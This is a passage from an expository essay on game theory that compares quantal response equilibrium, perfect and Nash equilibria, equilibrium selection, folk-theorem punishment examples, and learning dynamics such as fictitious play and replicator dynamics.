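- Continuity: Pⱼ(π) is a continuous and differentiable function of the payoffs, so small changes in payoffs never cause jumps in behaviour.
- Responsiveness: if an action's payoff rises and the others stay the same, the player chooses it more often, so ∂Pⱼ/∂πⱼ > 0.
- Monotonicity: players choose better actions more often than worse ones, so πⱼ > πₖ implies Pⱼ(π) > Pₖ(π).

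A regular QRE is a fixed point of regular quantal response functions. Monotonicity is a weak form of rational choice, under which players choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often. Together with continuity, it implies that players choose two actions with equal expected payoffs with equal probability.

The own-payoff effect holds in every regular QRE of the matching pennies game, whatever formula gives the choice probabilities. Suppose Row's payoff of 4 rises but Row doesn't play Up more often. Then Column has no reason to play Left less often, so Up earns Row strictly more than before and Down earns no more. By responsiveness, Row must then play Up more often, which contradicts the assumption. So when the payoff rises, Row plays Up more often, and Column responds by playing Left less often.

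The two approaches overlap only partly. Structural QRE is regular if the errors are interchangeable, which means that shuffling them among a player's actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent errors drawn from one distribution, with no limit on their size, meet this condition, and nearly all applications assume them. Some regular responses can't come from errors added to payoffs, because such errors make choices depend only on payoff differences. Luce's rule, for example, makes choice probabilities proportional to a power of the payoffs, so doubling every payoff leaves the probabilities unchanged, but adding a dollar to each payoff changes them. This dependence on payoff ratios may be more realistic when stakes vary widely, since a 25-cent mistake is unlikely in a decision about pennies and common in one about hundreds of dollars.

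### Games with several moves

For sequential games, McKelvey and Palfrey defined a version called agent quantal response equilibrium in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). In this version, players make a new error at each decision, just as Selten's players tremble separately at each move. They also take into account that they may err later themselves.

In the market game, the entrant earns 1 by staying out. If it enters, it earns 3 when the incumbent accommodates and 0 when the incumbent fights. The incumbent then earns 1 by accommodating and 0 by fighting. At λ = 1, the incumbent fights with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. The entrant therefore expects to earn 2.19 by entering, and does so 77% of the time.

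The answer changes if we write the game as a table and apply ordinary QRE. The incumbent now chooses a plan before knowing whether the entrant will come in, so planning to fight lowers its expected payoff by less, and it makes that error more often. At λ = 1 the incumbent plans to fight with probability 0.32 and the entrant comes in with probability 0.74. The 1998 paper points out that such predictions contradict the principle of invariance, by which rational players should treat two descriptions of the same strategic situation alike.

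The difference between choosing move by move and choosing a whole plan in advance can be large. In a centipede game, two players take turns, and at each turn the player either takes the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) compares ways of running this game in a laboratory. At λ = 0, where choices are uniformly random, a first player who decides move by move takes immediately with probability 1/2. If that player has three possible turns and chooses a plan in advance, the probability falls to 1/4, because there are four plans: take at the first, second or third turn, or never take.

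Agent QRE also avoids a problem that led to trembles. Every action has positive probability, so players can reach every decision point that chance moves don't rule out, and there they can use Bayes's rule to work out what has probably happened. As λ grows without bound, agent QREs approach a sequential equilibrium.

### The path from λ = 0

At λ = 0 there is one QRE, in which everybody randomises uniformly. As λ rises, this QRE moves along a curve. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that, for all but exceptional combinations of payoffs, the curve leads to a single Nash equilibrium, called the logit limit. The logit limit need not be trembling-hand perfect.

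Game 2 has two strict equilibria, (A, A) and (B, B):

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **B** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

It also has a mixed equilibrium in which each player plays A with probability 2/3. Along the path from λ = 0, the probability of A falls from 0.50 to 0.40 at λ = 0.5, 0.20 at λ = 1 and below 0.01 at λ = 3. The logit limit is (B, B), even though both players would earn twice as much at (A, A). Once λ exceeds about 3.1, two more QREs appear on a curve that never meets the path, one with a high probability of A and the other approaching the mixed equilibrium.

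The starting point explains the result, because B earns 2.5 on average against someone equally likely to play A or B, while A earns 2. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the equilibrium whose strategy earns more against such an opponent is called risk-dominant. In *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, Theodore Turocy shows that the path leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium under a monotonicity condition. He also compares the path with Harsanyi and Selten's earlier tracing procedure, which selects one equilibrium by moving gradually from initial beliefs to equilibrium play. In some games the curve bends backwards, so λ falls for a while. Software such as Gambit therefore follows the curve itself instead of steadily increasing λ.

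This selection is hard to read as a requirement of rationality because it depends on the units of each player's payoffs. Take the coordination game that pays (3, 1) at Row's favourite outcome, (1, 3) at Column's and nothing otherwise. Multiplying Row's payoffs by 100 changes neither Row's preferences nor the Nash equilibria. But Row now responds sharply while Column still chooses nearly at random, so Row settles on its favourite, Column follows, and the path ends at that outcome. If we multiply Column's payoffs instead, the path ends at Column's favourite. The logit limit is meaningful only if we have some reason to treat the two players' payoffs as measured on a common scale.

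### What the noise might be

The formula doesn't depend on why choices are noisy. Of the several explanations, the one closest to the psychologists' is that people misjudge payoffs, as they misjudge the brightness of lights.

Another interpretation of quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is that nobody errs. Each player may have tastes that the payoff table leaves out and choose the best action given those tastes, so that the choices look noisy to everyone else. McKelvey and Palfrey (1996), in *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games*, showed that QRE is equivalent to equilibrium in a game where players have such private payoffs. Harsanyi had used the same device in 1973 to justify mixed strategies, but he studied what happens as the private differences shrink to zero, while in a QRE they persist.

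Liu and Maccheroni (2023), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, asked what people in this situation need to know. They assume that everyone is rational and knows how tastes vary in each population, and that both facts are common belief. In one example, people from two populations play Matching Pennies for a payoff of 1. Each person's taste for heads and for tails is a random number between −2 and 2. Anyone who prefers one side by at least 1 will play it whatever they expect others to do, and 9/32 of the population has such a preference for each side. Everybody can therefore deduce that at least 28% of the others will play each side, which settles the choice of some people who were undecided. Repeating this reasoning raises the bound to 40%, then 45%, and eventually toward one half, which is the QRE.

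The deduction does not always narrow play down to the QRE. Liu and Maccheroni also apply it to the asymmetric game above with 9 in place of 4 and λ = 5, where it rules out almost nothing, although the game has only one QRE. Rationality and common belief in it don't guarantee QRE or Nash equilibrium, because they don't make people's expectations correct.

A third explanation is that precision takes effort. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) restates the result that logit QREs are exactly the Nash equilibria of an altered game, in which an action played with probability x earns an extra −(1/λ) log x. This bonus is large for rarely used actions, so a player who concentrates on one action gives it up. In equilibrium all actions must earn the same total, which rearranges to the logit formula. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) reaches the same formula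 by adding a term for entropy, a measure of randomness, to the individual player's decision problem. Economists who study rational inattention similarly assume that people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the mental effort of making it.

All these explanations assume that players have correct expectations but make noisy choices. Noisy belief equilibrium, which Friedman (2019) compares with QRE, instead assumes that players choose best responses to noisy beliefs.

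### Learning that stops short

Noise might also reflect inexperience. McKelvey and Palfrey expected players who repeatedly see what their actions earn to estimate payoffs more precisely. If so, λ should rise with practice, and play should eventually reach a Nash equilibrium. In *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023, revised 2025), Compte argues that play in some games never reaches one.

A player can learn from experience what an action earns only if the other players' behaviour stays stable. Compte therefore starts at λ = 0 and raises λ in small steps. At each step, all players repeatedly replace their probabilities with logit responses to one another's latest probabilities. If play settles down, players can estimate payoffs more accurately, and λ rises again. If play starts to cycle, past payoffs predict future ones poorly, and λ stops rising.

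In the matching pennies game with a payoff of 4, this process stops at a λ of about 1.5, where Row plays Up 73% of the time. Row moves towards Up when Column plays Left, and Column moves away from Left when Row plays Up. Above this λ, they overshoot by more each time.

Compte also gives a game with a strict equilibrium that players fail to reach. It has four actions, and the first three work like rock, paper, scissors. Action 2 earns 2 against action 1, action 3 earns 2 against action 2, and action 1 earns 2 against action 3. Action 4 earns 2 against action 3 and 1 against itself. Action 1 earns θ < 1 against action 4. All other combinations earn nothing. Both players choosing action 4 is a strict equilibrium, and action 4 weakly dominates action 1.

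When θ is 0.49, players' precision λ rises without limit and everyone learns to play action 4. When θ is 0.5, λ stops at about 3 and players choose action 4 only 43% of the time. When θ is 0.9, λ stops at 2.4 and they choose it 30% of the time. Action 1 is then nearly as good as action 4, so players with moderate precision use it often. This makes action 2 attractive, which makes action 3 attractive, which makes action 4 attractive again. Play would become stable again if λ rose above 29, but players who improve gradually never get there.

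This result depends on how players adjust as well as on the game. Compte's players all respond fully and at the same time, which tends to produce cycles. He acknowledges that more gradual adjustment would be more stable and would bring play closer to Nash equilibrium.

### Can a player with correct beliefs err and still be rational?

Players in a QRE have correct beliefs, so whether they are rational depends on what counts as their payoff. If the noise consists of private tastes, everyone is fully rational, and only an observer who can't see the tastes would think that anybody had made a mistake. QRE is then Nash equilibrium applied to a larger game that includes the tastes, rather than a rival to Nash equilibrium. Liu and Maccheroni stress that this defence applies only to structural QRE. They interpret regular QRE as a theory of bounded rationality, in which a player's payoffs are fixed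 and the player sometimes fails to choose the best action, much as Selten's players do.

The assumption that players misjudge their payoffs fits awkwardly with the assumption that their beliefs are correct. At λ = 1 in the matching pennies game, Row knows that Column plays Left 39% of the time, which makes Up worth 1.56 and Down 0.61. Yet Row plays Down 28% of the time and loses an average of 0.27 per game by doing so. Someone who can predict how often other people make mistakes should be able to compare two payoffs. Even if Row relies on a rough sense from experience rather than calculation, the same experience would show that Up pays better. The objection is weaker at high precision. At λ = 10 Row's errors lose only about 0.01 per game, and a sensible person might not bother to correct them.

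If attention takes effort, Row could be rational to accept the loss of 0.27 rather than think harder. But we need independent evidence of how much Row dislikes that effort, because for any logit player we can find a disutility of precision that makes their mistakes optimal.

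## How do the three concepts differ on the same game?

The three concepts give different predictions in Game 1, where each player has only two actions. In every Nash equilibrium, Column plays L and Row can play any mixture of T and B. Perfect equilibrium requires Row to play T, because Column might play R by mistake. QRE does not favour T as strongly, even though Column does sometimes play R in a QRE.

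### Game 1 at rising precision

Column earns 1 more from L than from R whatever Row does, so under logit quantal response Column plays R with probability r = 1/(1 + e^λ). Row's expected payoff is 1 from T and 1 − r from B, a difference of r, so Row plays T with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λr)).

| λ | Column plays R | Row plays T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.567 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.536 |
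| 5 | 0.007 | 0.508 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.500 |

Higher precision makes Row more sensitive to any given advantage, but it also shrinks the advantage, because Column slips less often. Eventually the advantage shrinks faster than Row's sensitivity grows, since r falls roughly as e^(−λ). The product λr peaks at about 0.28, when λ is near 1.3, and then falls to zero. Row therefore never plays T more than 57% of the time, and at the logit limit Row plays T and B with equal probability. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't trembling-hand perfect, because B is weakly dominated.

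Making B more dangerous doesn't change the logit limit. Suppose Row lost 100 instead of 1 by playing B when Column played R. Row would play T almost always at λ = 1 and 97% of the time at λ = 5, but only 51% of the time at λ = 10. So the logit limit can be a poor guide to what players do at moderate precision.

McKelvey and Palfrey made the same point in 1995 with a game in which each player has three actions. One is strictly dominated, and the other two earn the same unless the opponent plays the dominated action. Only one of those two is part of a perfect equilibrium, but the logit limit gives each probability 1/2.

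Both examples depend on an exact tie, like those that sequential games produce. If Row's payoff at (B, L) were 0.99, Row would play T 73% of the time at λ = 100 and almost always at λ = 1000. If it were 1.01, Row would end up playing B.

### Which equilibria can noisy players approach?

Row's probability of T tends to 1/2 only because both players become more precise at the same rate. If Column's precision is λ and Row's is k·e^λ, for some positive k, then as λ grows Row's probability of T tends to 1/(1 + e^(−k)), which is 0.73 for k = 1 and above 0.99 for k = 5. This requires Row's precision to grow exponentially with Column's. With k = 1, Row's precision is about 148 when Column's is 5.

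Velez and Brown define empirical equilibria as the Nash equilibria that are limits of regular QREs. In one of their examples, which has the same structure as Game 1, these are all the Nash equilibria in which Row plays T at least half the time. B never earns more than T, so a player who chooses better actions more often can't play B more than half the time. This rules out (B, L), a Nash equilibrium, but keeps many mixed equilibria that trembling-hand perfection excludes.

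Perfection can also allow an equilibrium that regular QRE rules out. In Myerson's three-by-three game, (Bottom, Right) is perfect because Row fears that Column will play Extra by mistake, in which case Top earns −9 and Bottom −7. Let c be the gap between these payoffs, which is 2 here. Near this equilibrium, Column earns about 7 less from Extra than from Right but almost the same from Left, so in a regular QRE Column plays Left at least as often as Extra. Top's expected payoff exceeds Bottom's by the probability of Left minus c times the probability of Extra. In versions of the game where c is 1 or less, Top therefore earns at least as much as Bottom, so Row plays Top at least as often and play never comes close to (Bottom, Right).

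Velez and Brown found that regular QREs can approach (Bottom, Right) only if c is above 1 for both players. By contrast, (Bottom, Right) is a perfect equilibrium for every positive c, and it is never a proper equilibrium. Velez and Brown argue that people's behaviour should depend on c. I agree, at least in their extreme case, where c is 100,000. Someone who might lose 100,000 by playing Top could sensibly avoid it even if Column hardly ever played Extra.

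Proper equilibrium makes players avoid a worse action almost completely, however small the loss. Logit players respond to the size of the loss relative to 1/λ. In Game 1 the loss from B vanishes faster than 1/λ, so in the limit it has no effect on their choices.

*A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reviews a variant of logit QRE whose limits are all perfect because it adds trembles that shrink slowly enough. Each player evaluates actions as if the others also made mistakes of a size proportional to t = 1/(1 + ln(1 + λ)), which falls much more slowly than λ rises. If these mistakes give R an extra probability of 0.05t in Game 1, Row plays T 54% of the time at λ = 10, 71% at λ = 100 and 99.8% at λ = 1000. The trembles have to be added explicitly because logit noise doesn't supply them.

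### Game 2: the better equilibrium or the safer one

In Game 2, each player earns 4 at (A, A) and 2 at (B, B). If they choose differently, the player who chose A earns 0 and the player who chose B earns 3. A is the better reply to A and B is the better reply to B, so neither strategy is weakly dominated and all three Nash equilibria are trembling-hand perfect. The mixed equilibrium is trivially perfect because it already gives every action some probability, so it can serve as its own sequence of trembles.

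Game theorists often compare equilibria like these by two criteria that Harsanyi and Selten developed in a 1988 book on equilibrium selection. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. (A, A) payoff-dominates the other two, one of which pays each player 2 and the other about 2.67. Risk dominance instead compares how much players lose by deviating alone. In a two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the strict equilibrium where the product of the two players' losses is larger (*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, 2020). In Game 2, a player who deviates alone loses 1 at (A, A) and 2 at (B, B). The products are 1 and 4, so (B, B) is risk-dominant.

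In a symmetric game, this test picks the action that does better against an opponent who chooses at random. B is better unless the other player plays A more than two thirds of the time, so a player who isn't sure what to expect has good reason to choose B.

The logit path from λ = 0 leads to (B, B), and this doesn't depend on the logit formula. Suppose Row plays A more than half the time in a regular QRE. By monotonicity, A must earn Row at least as much as B, so Column plays A at least two thirds of the time. By the same argument for Column, Row does too. So no regular QRE has either player choosing A with a probability between 1/2 and 2/3. A continuous path that starts with both players choosing A half the time can't cross that gap, so the only Nash equilibrium it can reach is (B, B).

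Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, derived the corresponding conditions for almost all two-by-two coordination games. They assumed that all players respond to payoff differences in the same way and don't favour an action because of its label. Whenever the conditions single out one equilibrium, it is the risk-dominant one. In some games where the players' payoffs differ, the conditions leave more than one equilibrium connected to the starting point.

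The gap between the two equilibria can be narrower without changing the result. Here is a version of Game 2 with higher payoffs:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8, 8 | 0, 4 |
| **B** | 4, 0 | 6, 6 |

A player who deviates alone now loses 4 at (A, A) and 6 at (B, B), so (B, B) is still risk-dominant. In the mixed equilibrium, each player plays A with probability 0.6. Along the logit path, the probability of A falls to 0.27 at λ = 0.3 and 0.06 at λ = 0.5. The path would lead to (A, A) only if the payoff there were more than 10.

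We can't easily extend the rule to larger games. *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (2026) derives a selection rule for one class of coordination games under a different kind of smoothing, and leaves the limits of logit QRE in games with more than two actions to future work.

Maximising expected payoff doesn't determine whether rational players should choose (A, A) or (B, B). Both are strict equilibria, so a player who is confident of the other's choice has a single best response. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that talking before playing may not help in games like this. A player who intends to play B still prefers the other to play A, because that raises their own payoff from 2 to 3. Players would therefore promise to play A whatever they intended, so the other player learns nothing from the promise.

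*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) finds that when the higher-payoff equilibrium is also the safer one, noisy learners settle on it whatever their attitude to risk.

### Repetition and the folk theorem

Game 2 has three equilibria, but repeating a game can create infinitely many. In the prisoner's dilemma that Goeree and colleagues use, each player earns 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 12 and the cooperator gets 0. If the players meet once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

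If the players meet repeatedly with no known last round, they can cooperate in equilibrium. Suppose each cooperates until someone defects, then always defects. A player who defects gains 5 once and then loses 3 in every later round, so defecting isn't worthwhile for anyone patient enough. This doesn't work if both players know which round is the last. They will defect in that round whatever has happened, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

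The folk theorem generalises this. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff that the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. It is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma above. Take any average payoffs that the players could achieve together and that give each of them more than their minmax payoff. If the players are patient enough, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives them those averages, because the threat of punishment deters them from deviating. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, long before anyone published a proof.

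People usually cite the folk theorem to explain cooperation, but it puts no limit on how pointless the behaviour that punishment enforces can be.

### A hundred dials

An extreme example comes from the online forum LessWrong. A hundred prisoners each have a dial that they can set anywhere from 30 to 100. In every round, the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the hundred settings, and each prisoner wants it as low as possible. Turning a dial down always lowers the temperature, so 30 is strictly dominant in a single round, and the only equilibrium of that one-round game is everyone choosing 30.

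Suppose instead that everybody follows this rule in every round. Set the dial to 99, unless somebody set theirs below the required level in the previous round, in which case set it to 100 for this round. The required level is therefore 99 in ordinary rounds and 100 in punishment rounds. There are two ways to deviate, and neither pays:

- In an ordinary round, a prisoner who chooses 30 brings the temperature down from 99 to 98.31, a gain of 0.69. The next round is then at 100 instead of 99, which costs 1.
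- In a punishment round, a prisoner who chooses 30 brings the temperature down from 100 to 99.3, a gain of 0.70. The next round is then another punishment round at 100 instead of an ordinary one at 99, which again costs 1.

A prisoner does best to follow the rule if they value the next round at least 70% as much as the present one. Always choosing 30 doesn't help, because the others will then always choose 100, and the temperature will stay at 99.3. This is the prisoners' minmax level, so by the folk theorem, prisoners who are patient enough can sustain any constant temperature below it in equilibrium.

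Whether the threat is credible depends on how long the punishment lasts. *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"*, another LessWrong essay, describes a version in which one deviation makes everyone choose 100 forever. That is also a Nash equilibrium, but the threat isn't credible, because once the punishment has started, nothing a prisoner does can affect later rounds, so each would rather choose 30. A commenter on the essay concludes that the example isn't subgame perfect. That is true of eternal punishment but not of the one-round version, in which prisoners who fail to punish are punished themselves.

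Nash equilibrium considers only one player changing strategy at a time. If two prisoners always chose 30 and the other 98 always punished them by choosing 100, the temperature would be 98.6, below 99. Any two prisoners who could trust each other would escape the equilibrium, and everyone else would benefit too.

### Do mistakes cool the room?

Trembles rule out eternal punishment, because someone eventually makes a mistake, and then the others no longer want to punish. They don't rule out one-round punishment. Each deviation loses at least 0.30 more than it gains, so following the rule remains the best response if mistakes are rare enough. But Selten defined perfect equilibrium for finite games, and his definition doesn't carry over automatically to a game that never ends. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) discusses a game with infinitely many actions in which the only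 equilibrium, which is also perfect, uses a weakly dominated strategy.

Suppose instead that mistakes happen at a fixed rate, so that in each round every prisoner independently has a probability ε of setting the dial to 30 by accident. If somebody else slips in the same round, the next round will be a punishment round anyway, so a deliberate deviation brings no extra punishment. For a very patient prisoner, the expected loss from deviating is (1 − ε)^100, including the effects of the prisoner's own slips and the slightly cooler rooms that errors produce. To deter deviation, this loss must be at least 0.70, the gain from deviating in a punishment round, so ε can be at most about 0.0036.

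So the equilibrium fails once each prisoner slips in more than about 0.36% of rounds. Even at that low rate, someone in a group of a hundred slips in 30% of rounds. The limit is lower for less patient prisoners, falling to about 0.25% if they value the next round at 90% of the present one.

The calculation assumes that slips are independent and only go downward, that everyone learns whether someone deviated, and that the prisoners expect each other to return to the rule after any slip. The last assumption is questionable, because a prisoner who has chosen 30 ten times in a row is probably not slipping. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, also on LessWrong, points out that if one person always chooses 30, the others face a punishment round next time whatever they do, so they might as well choose 30 too.

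The same essay gives a more robust rule. The required level starts at 99 − m degrees, and in each later round it is 99 − m plus one degree for every person who deviated in the previous round, up to a maximum of 100. With m = 10, the prisoners sit at 89 degrees, but even if ten people are already deviating, one more deviation still makes the next round hotter. By my calculation, the equilibrium under this rule would survive slips in 5% of rounds, so a somewhat less terrible equilibrium can be much harder to escape.

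QRE also allows a mistake that the calculation above left out, which is turning the dial up from 99 to 100 in an ordinary round. This warms the room by only 0.01 degrees, and nobody punishes it. If λ is 35 per degree, a logit prisoner does it about 41% of the time. Ordinary rounds are then at about 99.4 degrees, so a punishment round is only about 0.6 degrees worse, which is less than the 0.70 degrees a prisoner gains by deviating. The threat of punishment can work only if λ is above about 85. If two settings make the room's temperature differ by 0.01 degrees, people with λ = 85 pick the better one 70% of the time.

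We can also follow QRE from λ = 0, as we did in Game 2. At λ = 0 everyone sets their dial at random and the average is 65. Nobody's choice depends on what happened before, so a prisoner has nothing to fear from later rounds and favours lower settings for their immediate effect. If precision rises and everyone continues to ignore the past, the average falls to about 39 at λ = 10 and 30.6 at λ = 100, and approaches 30, the pleasant equilibrium. The 99-degree equilibrium passes the perfection test as long as mistakes are rare enough, because the test doesn't depend on how the prisoners came to expect punishment for cooling the room.

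### Which concept contains which

Every perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and so is every logit limit. Velez and Brown note that every proper equilibrium is also an empirical equilibrium, meaning a limit of regular QREs. Since proper equilibria always exist and are always perfect, every finite game has at least one equilibrium that is both perfect and a limit of regular QREs. But the set of perfect equilibria and the set of these limits can each include equilibria that the other lacks, as Game 1 and Myerson's game show. A QRE at a fixed λ is usually in none of these sets, because players still choose actions that aren't best responses.

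| Concept | How it relates to the others | Game 1 | Game 2 | What counts as rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Contains every perfect equilibrium and every logit limit | L, with any mixture of T and B | (A, A), (B, B) and the mixed equilibrium | A best response to what the others actually do |
| Perfect equilibrium | Always Nash, but not always a limit of QREs | L and T | All three | A best response that stays best when the others make some pattern of very rare mistakes |
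| Limit of regular QREs | Always Nash if players approach best response, but not always perfect | L, with T at least half the time | All three | Choosing better actions more often, with mistakes that disappear in the limit |
| Logit limit from λ = 0 | One of the limits of regular QREs, but not always perfect | L, with T exactly half the time | (B, B) | The same, with equal precision for everyone and a start from random play |
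| Logit QRE at λ = 1 | Usually not Nash | L 73% and T 57% of the time | A 20% of the time | Correct expectations about the others, but only a tendency to choose the better action |

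## Which equilibria do ordinary learning rules reach, and which do they avoid?

Nash's mass-action argument assumes that players have already learned which actions give the highest payoffs and that their behaviour has settled. To find out whether and where players settle, we have to specify how they learn. Most of the literature uses a few simple rules. These rules are all uncoupled, meaning that players use only their own payoffs and what the others have done.

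### Four learning rules

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. Each player counts the opponent's past actions, treats the frequencies as the probabilities of the opponent's next action, and plays a best response. Players can also start with prior weights, which work like imaginary past observations. If Row starts with weight w on R and a total weight of W on all of Column's actions, and then sees R n times in t rounds, Row expects R with probability

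(w + n) / (W + t).

Smoothed best response replaces the best response with a logit response. In the version that So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, study, the players' mixed strategies x move part of the way towards it in each round:

x(t) = (1 − η) x(t − 1) + η Φ(x(t − 1)).

Here Φ(x) is the list of logit responses to x, and the step size η lies between 0 and 1. We can think of η as the fraction of members in large populations who reconsider their choice each round. Play stops changing only where x = Φ(x), which is the definition of a logit QRE.

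Replicator dynamics come from biology, where they describe how the shares of different types in a population change. An action's share grows in proportion to how much better it does than the average:

ẋₐ = xₐ(πₐ − π̄).

Here ẋₐ is the rate at which the share of action a changes, πₐ is its expected payoff, and π̄ is the population's average payoff. If nobody uses an action, its share stays at zero.

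Individuals can also produce the replicator equation by learning with exponential weights. Each player keeps a running total yₐ of what each action would have earned so far, and plays action a with probability proportional to exp(yₐ). The log ratio of two actions' probabilities is then yₐ − y_b, which changes at the rate πₐ − π_b, the difference between their current payoffs. The replicator equation implies the same rate. *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations* (Bravo and Mertikopoulos, 2014) shows by differentiating the formula that the two rules coincide in continuous time. Logit QRE uses the same exponential formula but applies it to current payoffs instead of accumulated ones. Under exponential weights, a small constant advantage adds up until the player almost always takes the better action.

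No-regret learning is a property that many rules share. A player's regret after T rounds is

max over a of Σₜ [u(a, others' actions in round t) − u(what the player actually did in round t)],

which is how much more the best single action would have earned, if the player had used it throughout and the others had done the same as before. A rule has no regret if regret per round falls to zero or below, whatever the others do. Exponential weights have this property if players gradually reduce the weight they put on the totals.

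### Average play and actual play

Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. In the mixed equilibrium, each plays A half the time and earns 1/2 on average. Now suppose both use fictitious play, starting with a prior weight of 1 on A and 1.5 on B. Each expects the other to play B, so both play A. The weights become 2 and 1.5, so each expects A and plays B. The weights then become 2 and 2.5, and both play A again.

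Each player's average play approaches half A and half B, as in the mixed equilibrium, but the players choose the same action as each other in every round and never earn anything. Playing either action throughout would have earned a player about 1/2 per round, so fictitious play is not a no-regret rule.

Researchers distinguish time-average convergence, where only the players' average play approaches an equilibrium, from last-iterate convergence, where their current strategies approach one. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) describes last-iterate convergence as the stronger form.

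Replicator dynamics in the asymmetric matching pennies game show the difference clearly. Let p be the probability that Row plays Up and q the probability that Column plays Left. With a payoff of 4 for Row at Up and Left, the equations are

ṗ = p(1 − p)(5q − 1) and q̇ = q(1 − q)(1 − 2p).

Differentiating shows that p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)⁴ never changes, so play follows a closed loop around the Nash equilibrium at p = 1/2 and q = 1/5. If both players start at one half, Row's probability of Up swings between 0.11 and 0.89 and Column's probability of Left between 0.04 and 0.50. Over each loop, however, the average of each probability equals its equilibrium value. The logarithm of p/(1 − p) changes at the rate 5q − 1 and returns to its starting value after each loop, so 5q − 1 must average zero and q must average 1/5. The same argument gives an average of 1/2 for p.

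Average play approaches equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game if both players have no regret. Suppose each player's regret per round is at most ε and Row has earned an average of V per round. Then no single action would have earned Row more than V + ε per round against Column's average play, and no single action by Column would have held Row's average play below V − ε. So if both players played their average strategies, neither could gain more than 2ε by switching.

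Outside zero-sum games, no-regret learning guarantees only that average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are joint patterns of play that no player could beat by committing in advance to one fixed action. In *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, Boone and Mertikopoulos discuss an example by Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk in which players have negative regret forever while using only strictly dominated strategies.

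Two players can each do better than any fixed action would have done, even though they always play strictly dominated actions. Suppose each player gets 1 if both choose the same side, left or right, and 0 otherwise. Each side also has a wasteful version, which lowers its user's payoff by 1/3 whatever the other player does. If both players alternate sides together, always using the wasteful versions, each gets 2/3 per round. A player who stuck to one side without the waste would have averaged only 1/2, because the other player would have been on the opposite side half the time. Players who use exponential weights don't end up like this, because the total payoff of a strictly dominated action falls steadily further behind that of the action that dominates it.

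### Strict equilibria attract nearby play

In a strict equilibrium, each player's action beats every alternative by some margin. A small change in the others' behaviour doesn't remove that margin, so players who start near the equilibrium have a reason to move closer to it.

Boone and Mertikopoulos report a series of results showing that, for a large family of learning rules that includes exponential weights, an equilibrium is both stable and attracting only if it is strict. Stable means that play starting nearby stays nearby, and attracting means that such play eventually converges to the equilibrium. Bravo and Mertikopoulos found that strict equilibria keep attracting nearby play with high probability even when players observe their payoffs with large random errors.

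In Game 2, both (A, A) and (B, B) are strict, so the outcome depends on where play starts. If both players have the same probability x of playing A, the replicator equation becomes

ẋ = x(1 − x)(3x − 2).

Play goes to (A, A) from any x between 2/3 and 1, and to (B, B) from any x between 0 and 2/3. Fictitious play has the same threshold for initial beliefs. Players who start by expecting their opponent to choose at random therefore learn (B, B), the equilibrium that the logit path selects.

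Smoothed best response makes it harder to stay at (A, A). At λ = 3 there is no QRE near (A, A), so even players who begin by always choosing A end up choosing B more than 99% of the time. At λ = 5 players end up near (A, A), provided both start by choosing A with probability above about 0.74.

### Why mixed equilibria are hard to learn

Players in a mixed equilibrium are indifferent among the actions they use. If Row's probabilities drift, Row's own payoffs give Row no reason to correct them, and only Column's reaction can bring play back. In Game 2 that reaction moves play further from the equilibrium. If Column plays A slightly more than 2/3 of the time, A becomes better for Row, and when Row plays A more often, A becomes better for Column too. In matching pennies Column's reaction does push Row back, but too late, so their probabilities circle the equilibrium.

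Small departures from an equilibrium combine several patterns of movement, each of which grows or shrinks at its own rate. By a result from linear algebra, these rates add up to the sum of the effects that each player's departure has on that player's own incentives. Those effects are all zero, because the gap between the expected payoffs of Row's two actions depends only on Column's probabilities, and vice versa. The rates therefore add up to zero, so if one pattern shrinks, another must grow. At best, no pattern grows or shrinks and play cycles.

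Under smoothed best response, players also move away from their own current strategy towards the logit response, which reduces the growth rate of every deviation from equilibrium by the same amount. This turns loops into inward spirals, but a deviation that was already growing still grows once players are precise enough. *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games* (Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2004) shows that if a two-player game has an isolated equilibrium where both players use all their actions, and the QREs near it are stable for every form of smoothing, then the game must be zero-sum or a rescaled version of a zero-sum game. Rescaling here means multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding amounts that depend only on the other player's action.

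In such games, including the asymmetric matching pennies game, smoothed best response in continuous time reaches the only QRE from any starting point. In games like Game 2, where rescaling can give both players the same payoffs, the mixed equilibrium is unstable under every form of smoothing. Glenn Ellison and Drew Fudenberg found three-by-three games that fall between these two groups, with a mixed equilibrium that is stable under some forms of smoothing and unstable under others.

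### Shapley's game

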